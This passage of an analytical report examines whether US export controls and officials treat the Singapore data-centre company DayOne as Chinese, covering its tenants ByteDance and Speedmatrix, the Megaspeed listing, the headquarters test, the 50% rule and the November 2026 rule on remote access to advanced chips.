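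Lenders would want to know quickly, because their loans are repaid from tenants' rent, and DayOne had just increased its Malaysian borrowing to US$7.2 billion. The Business Times' sources also said that DayOne needed to cut the connection before investors would look at its prospects again. DayOne could give up 18 megawatts at little cost, but it could not drop ByteDance without losing most of its income.

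It is unclear who used the 18 megawatts. The Business Times describes Megaspeed as one of many neoclouds in the region that give Chinese customers remote access to advanced Nvidia chips. It also cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran such chips for Alibaba at another Johor data centre, owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Something similar may have happened at DayOne's site, but that is a guess based on Speedmatrix's work elsewhere.

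### How Bridge Data Centres handled Megaspeed

Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, replaced Megaspeed much earlier. Bridge, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, had set aside 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed in Malaysia, nearly four times what Speedmatrix rented from DayOne. In February 2026 it told its lenders that Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud company, had taken over all of that space. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* made the change public in April. Bridge gave no reason in its letter to lenders, but it was seeking billions of dollars in new loans at about the same time, and US officials were already investigating Megaspeed.

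DayOne seems to have waited until the US government acted, nine months after Bridge's letter. That looks slow, since anyone renting to Megaspeed could have read about the investigation by April at the latest. But a landlord may not be able to end a long contract on suspicion alone, and the listing may have given DayOne the legal grounds it lacked. Bridge had a replacement tenant ready, which would have made it easier to end its contract early.

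The press reports don't give the date Speedmatrix moved in, which matters for judging how well DayOne checks its tenants, though it is only part of the evidence. If Speedmatrix signed before the investigation became known, DayOne could reasonably have missed the problem. Accepting it as a tenant afterwards would be harder to excuse, particularly if Speedmatrix was looking for space because Megaspeed had lost its place at Bridge.

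Removing a tenant does not determine where its chips go. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites several times in 2025 and saw very large numbers of AI servers at Bridge, which was Megaspeed's biggest location by far. Free Malaysia Today could not establish where the servers went after Zenlayer took over the space, and Nvidia would not say whether it had returned to check. The same question will arise at DayOne's site when Speedmatrix leaves, because the landlord has no claim to the servers and the tenant can normally take them.

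## Whether US rules and officials treat DayOne as Chinese

US export rules have no single definition of a Chinese company. One rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and another on how much of the company is owned by firms on the Entity List. A third, new in November 2026, depends on who uses a data centre's computing power. DayOne can fall outside one rule and still be affected by another.

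### Headquarters and parent companies

BIS restated the headquarters test on 31 May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company anywhere in the world if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, includes China, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

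The requirement dates from November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved it into a much wider licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that scheme. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, and BIS issued the guidance to tell them it had not.

Because DayOne is headquartered in Singapore, the test could apply to it only through a parent. BIS did not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company" in the guidance. In ordinary usage, an ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of control. Until the end of 2024, DayOne's was GDS, its majority owner, based in Shanghai. On that reading, anyone supplying advanced chips to GDS International in 2024 needed a licence, even for a site in Johor.

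GDS's current 19.4% stake does not make it DayOne's parent in the ordinary sense. Coatue and Hillhouse each own slightly more, and GDS no longer counts DayOne as a subsidiary. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the guidance as covering "subsidiaries" of companies headquartered in those places, which would exclude a company in which GDS has only a minority stake. But the firm's paraphrase does not bind BIS.

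Adding Hillhouse's shares to GDS's makes little difference here, because the test depends on whether DayOne has a parent company, not on the total percentage of Chinese ownership. GDS and Hillhouse are separate firms that together hold 39%, and neither is a parent unless an agreement lets it direct DayOne.

BIS could still take a broader view. Another law firm, Wiley, reports in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* that BIS advised exporters in May 2025 to check a customer's date of incorporation and ownership structure to work out where it is headquartered. A recently formed company with Chinese owners may be buying for someone else. DayOne dates only from 2022 and has a Chinese founding shareholder, so a careful exporter would probably ask questions. The other investors' stakes should be large enough to resolve most of them, but an exporter would need to see the shareholders' deed to rule out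 control by contract.

In practice the test matters more for DayOne's tenants, because they bring the chips. ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing, so its suppliers need a licence to send it advanced chips in Malaysia, even if a non-Chinese company owns the building. BIS gave landlords some reassurance in May, saying that "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise follow the rules need not, until further notice, stop using, storing or servicing chips because of the guidance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

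### Owners on the Entity List

BIS can add companies that aren't Chinese to the Entity List, such as Megaspeed, which is Singaporean. It could list DayOne directly if it saw a similar risk of diversion, regardless of who owned the shares.

DayOne's ownership would matter under a separate rule, usually called the 50% rule or Affiliates Rule. BIS published it in September 2025 to extend the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries, so the rule's return may depend on diplomacy.

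If the rule came back in January, it would not cover DayOne, based on the company's reported shareholdings. Even if GDS and Hillhouse were both on the Entity List, other companies on the list would have to own about another 11% of DayOne for the rule to apply. In 2024, when GDS owned 52.7%, adding GDS alone to the list would have been enough, had the rule existed then.

A much smaller stake could still cause DayOne trouble if its owner were on the list. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig that predates the 2026 measures, warns that any involvement by a listed company, including ownership, calls for extra checks and may block a transaction until BIS approves it. If BIS listed GDS, DayOne's lenders and suppliers would probably want GDS to sell its stake, even though it is far below 50%.

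### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent access to them abroad. This did not count as an export because the chips stayed where they were. BIS concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

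In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to close this gap. The bill would expand the government's authority to restrict foreign adversaries' use of sensitive technology through cloud services, so its effect on a company like DayOne would depend on the rules BIS then wrote. BIS acted without the bill, which at that point had passed only the House.

BIS filed its own rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Because it is an "interim final rule", BIS could still revise it after public comments close on 19 January 2027. The main new control covers advanced chips anywhere in the world. A company needs a licence to export or transfer them if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country. In US export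 law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s.

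That is very little compared with the capacity of DayOne's sites. Epoch AI estimates the Nusajaya campus's capacity at the equivalent of 584,000 H100s, about 770 times the threshold. If Chinese companies used even 0.2% of that capacity, the campus would exceed the threshold. The 18 megawatts that Speedmatrix rented could power more than 10,000 H100s.

Splitting the work between sites would not necessarily avoid the threshold, because it also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. A tenant that ran its halls in Johor and Batam as one network might have to count them together. DayOne might not know that the tenant had linked them.

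The control also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre starts providing this much computing to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, the change requires a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case.

ByteDance may avoid part of this through the exemption for commercial recommender systems. If it does use its DayOne sites for video and shopping, much of the capacity could qualify. But Asia Times, citing a Financial Times report from November 2025, says ByteDance and Alibaba were training AI models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia's best chips. Its account does not place that work at DayOne. Any such training would fall outside the exemption, and DayOne could not easily detect it at its sites.

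### Landlord, cloud company or user

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the companies that supply or control the chips, not the remote Chinese user, to apply for a licence. For a change of use, it names the data centre's owner, its operator, "or other party making the transfer". A cloud company that owns the servers and sells time on them easily fits this description. DayOne could argue that it provides only space and electricity, and that its tenants provide the computing. But it owns the data centre, so leaving the licence entirely to its tenants would be risky.

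The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. DayOne has sites in the first four. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets certain reporting conditions.

The table shows how the requirements would apply to advanced chips newly delivered to DayOne's sites in those four countries.

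| Who owns the chips | Who uses them | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | ByteDance | Yes, under the headquarters test |
| Oracle | Non-Chinese customers | No, if the reporting conditions are met |
| Oracle | Chinese customers, above the threshold | Yes, unless for a commercial recommender system |
| A Singaporean or Australian cloud company | Non-Chinese customers | Yes, because of the destination |
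| DayOne itself | Non-Chinese customers | Yes, because of the destination |

DayOne would gain little from proving that it is not Chinese, because in these countries only American companies are exempt from the destination requirement. Neither Coatue nor GDS is DayOne's parent, so their investments make it neither American nor Chinese for this purpose. Proving that it is not Chinese would still improve DayOne's chance of getting a licence, since BIS would presumably look harder at an applicant with a Chinese parent.

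The rule also makes DayOne's minority shareholders relevant, which the headquarters test does not. Data centres and chip exporters must check their customers for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China or the other listed places. BIS sets no minimum percentage in its summary of this duty. If DayOne bought chips itself, its supplier would have to consider GDS's 19.4% stake, even though a stake of that size would not by itself require a licence.

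Data center landlords faced some legal risk even before November. US export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale, so an operator outside the United States can be liable for dealing with a chip it knows was exported illegally. The law firm Greenberg Traurig put the maximum civil penalty at about US$370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It advised operators that only host other people's chips to find out who owns and uses the chips, and to write leases they can end if a tenant breaks US law.

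Older contracts may also be a problem. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "significant but contestable". If BIS pursued those arrangements, it might ask who had used Speedmatrix's servers at DayOne and what DayOne knew about it.

### What officials and legislators have said

The main official statements on remote access concern Chinese companies in general, or Megaspeed. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, but it did not name any data centre operator. Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that current rules let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect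 access* (2026). His objection would apply to some uses of a DayOne building, but it does not address DayOne's ownership.

The same officials disagree about how strict to be. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is odd because BIS enforces it. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

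Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping on the day BIS issued the rule, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. DayOne therefore can't rely on the wording of the rules alone, because BIS has discretion over licences and listings, and the administration may use that discretion differently as its relations with Beijing change.

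BIS has also put pressure on host governments by warning that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia's quick response to the Megaspeed listing suggests that it took the warning seriously. A dispute between the US and Malaysia could hurt DayOne more than most questions about its shareholders.

### A new label or a separate company

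Asia Tech Review calls DayOne a "Singapore flip", a phrase that became popular after Meta agreed to buy the AI start-up Manus for US$2.5 billion. Manus had been a Chinese company with Chinese investors and mostly Chinese staff. It moved its headquarters to Singapore and closed its offices in China, which allowed an American company to buy it. Asia Tech Review sees DayOne as a larger version of the same idea, which other companies could copy by separating their foreign assets, diluting the parent's stake, bringing in well-known investors and directors, and perhaps choosing a new name. It says ByteDance explored similar structures for TikTok before it had to sell the American business.

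The comparison is only partly fair to DayOne. Manus moved an existing Chinese business abroad, while DayOne's data centres were outside mainland China from the start. DayOne's new investors also put in billions of dollars and took most of the shares, which is more than rebranding. But Manus left China altogether, while DayOne still has GDS as a shareholder, Huang as a director and ByteDance as its main source of income.

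Asia Tech Review argued that the arrangement works only if the separation is real. It suggested that Huang might have to give up all involvement, and GDS might have to sell more shares, to satisfy regulators, lawmakers or investors who worry about a Chinese firm's access to important data. At the time, Huang was chairman and GDS owned an estimated 24%. GDS's stake has since fallen, and Huang is no longer chairman, though he still has a board seat.

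A complete withdrawal by GDS would change little under the headquarters test or the 50% rule, which its stake does not trigger now. It would help mainly with customers, lenders and politicians, who can set stricter standards than the law does. GDS also has a strong reason to keep its remaining 19.4%, which would be worth about US$3.9 billion at the US$20 billion valuation planned for the listing. It invested US$405 million in the business and has already recovered most of that.

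Another view is that ownership is the wrong concern, because a Chinese company can train a model just as well in an American-owned building. Megaspeed's use of the American-owned Bridge supports this view, and BIS's November rule is consistent with it because it regulates use. But DayOne's owners and managers still matter to an American tenant with valuable models on its servers, even if no Chinese company uses chips there, because a landlord's staff can enter the building and may help install or repair equipment. Greenberg Traurig advises tenants to consider who has that physical access.

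Gary Wojtaszek, the GDS director who also sat on DayOne's board, doubts that chip controls can work. He told Asia Times that a Chinese company can send its data abroad, train a model there and bring the model home. He stands to benefit from looser controls, but there is evidence for the route he describes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers. The arrangement did not appear to break any law.

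Wojtaszek was speaking before the November rule, which would probably cover a case like that one. At the usual eight chips per server, 300 servers hold 2,400 chips, and if they were H100s they would total about three times the new threshold. BIS can now restrict the computing a Chinese company rents in Johor, but his point about the trained models such a company takes home still stands. When BIS issued the rule, it also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification written specifically for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
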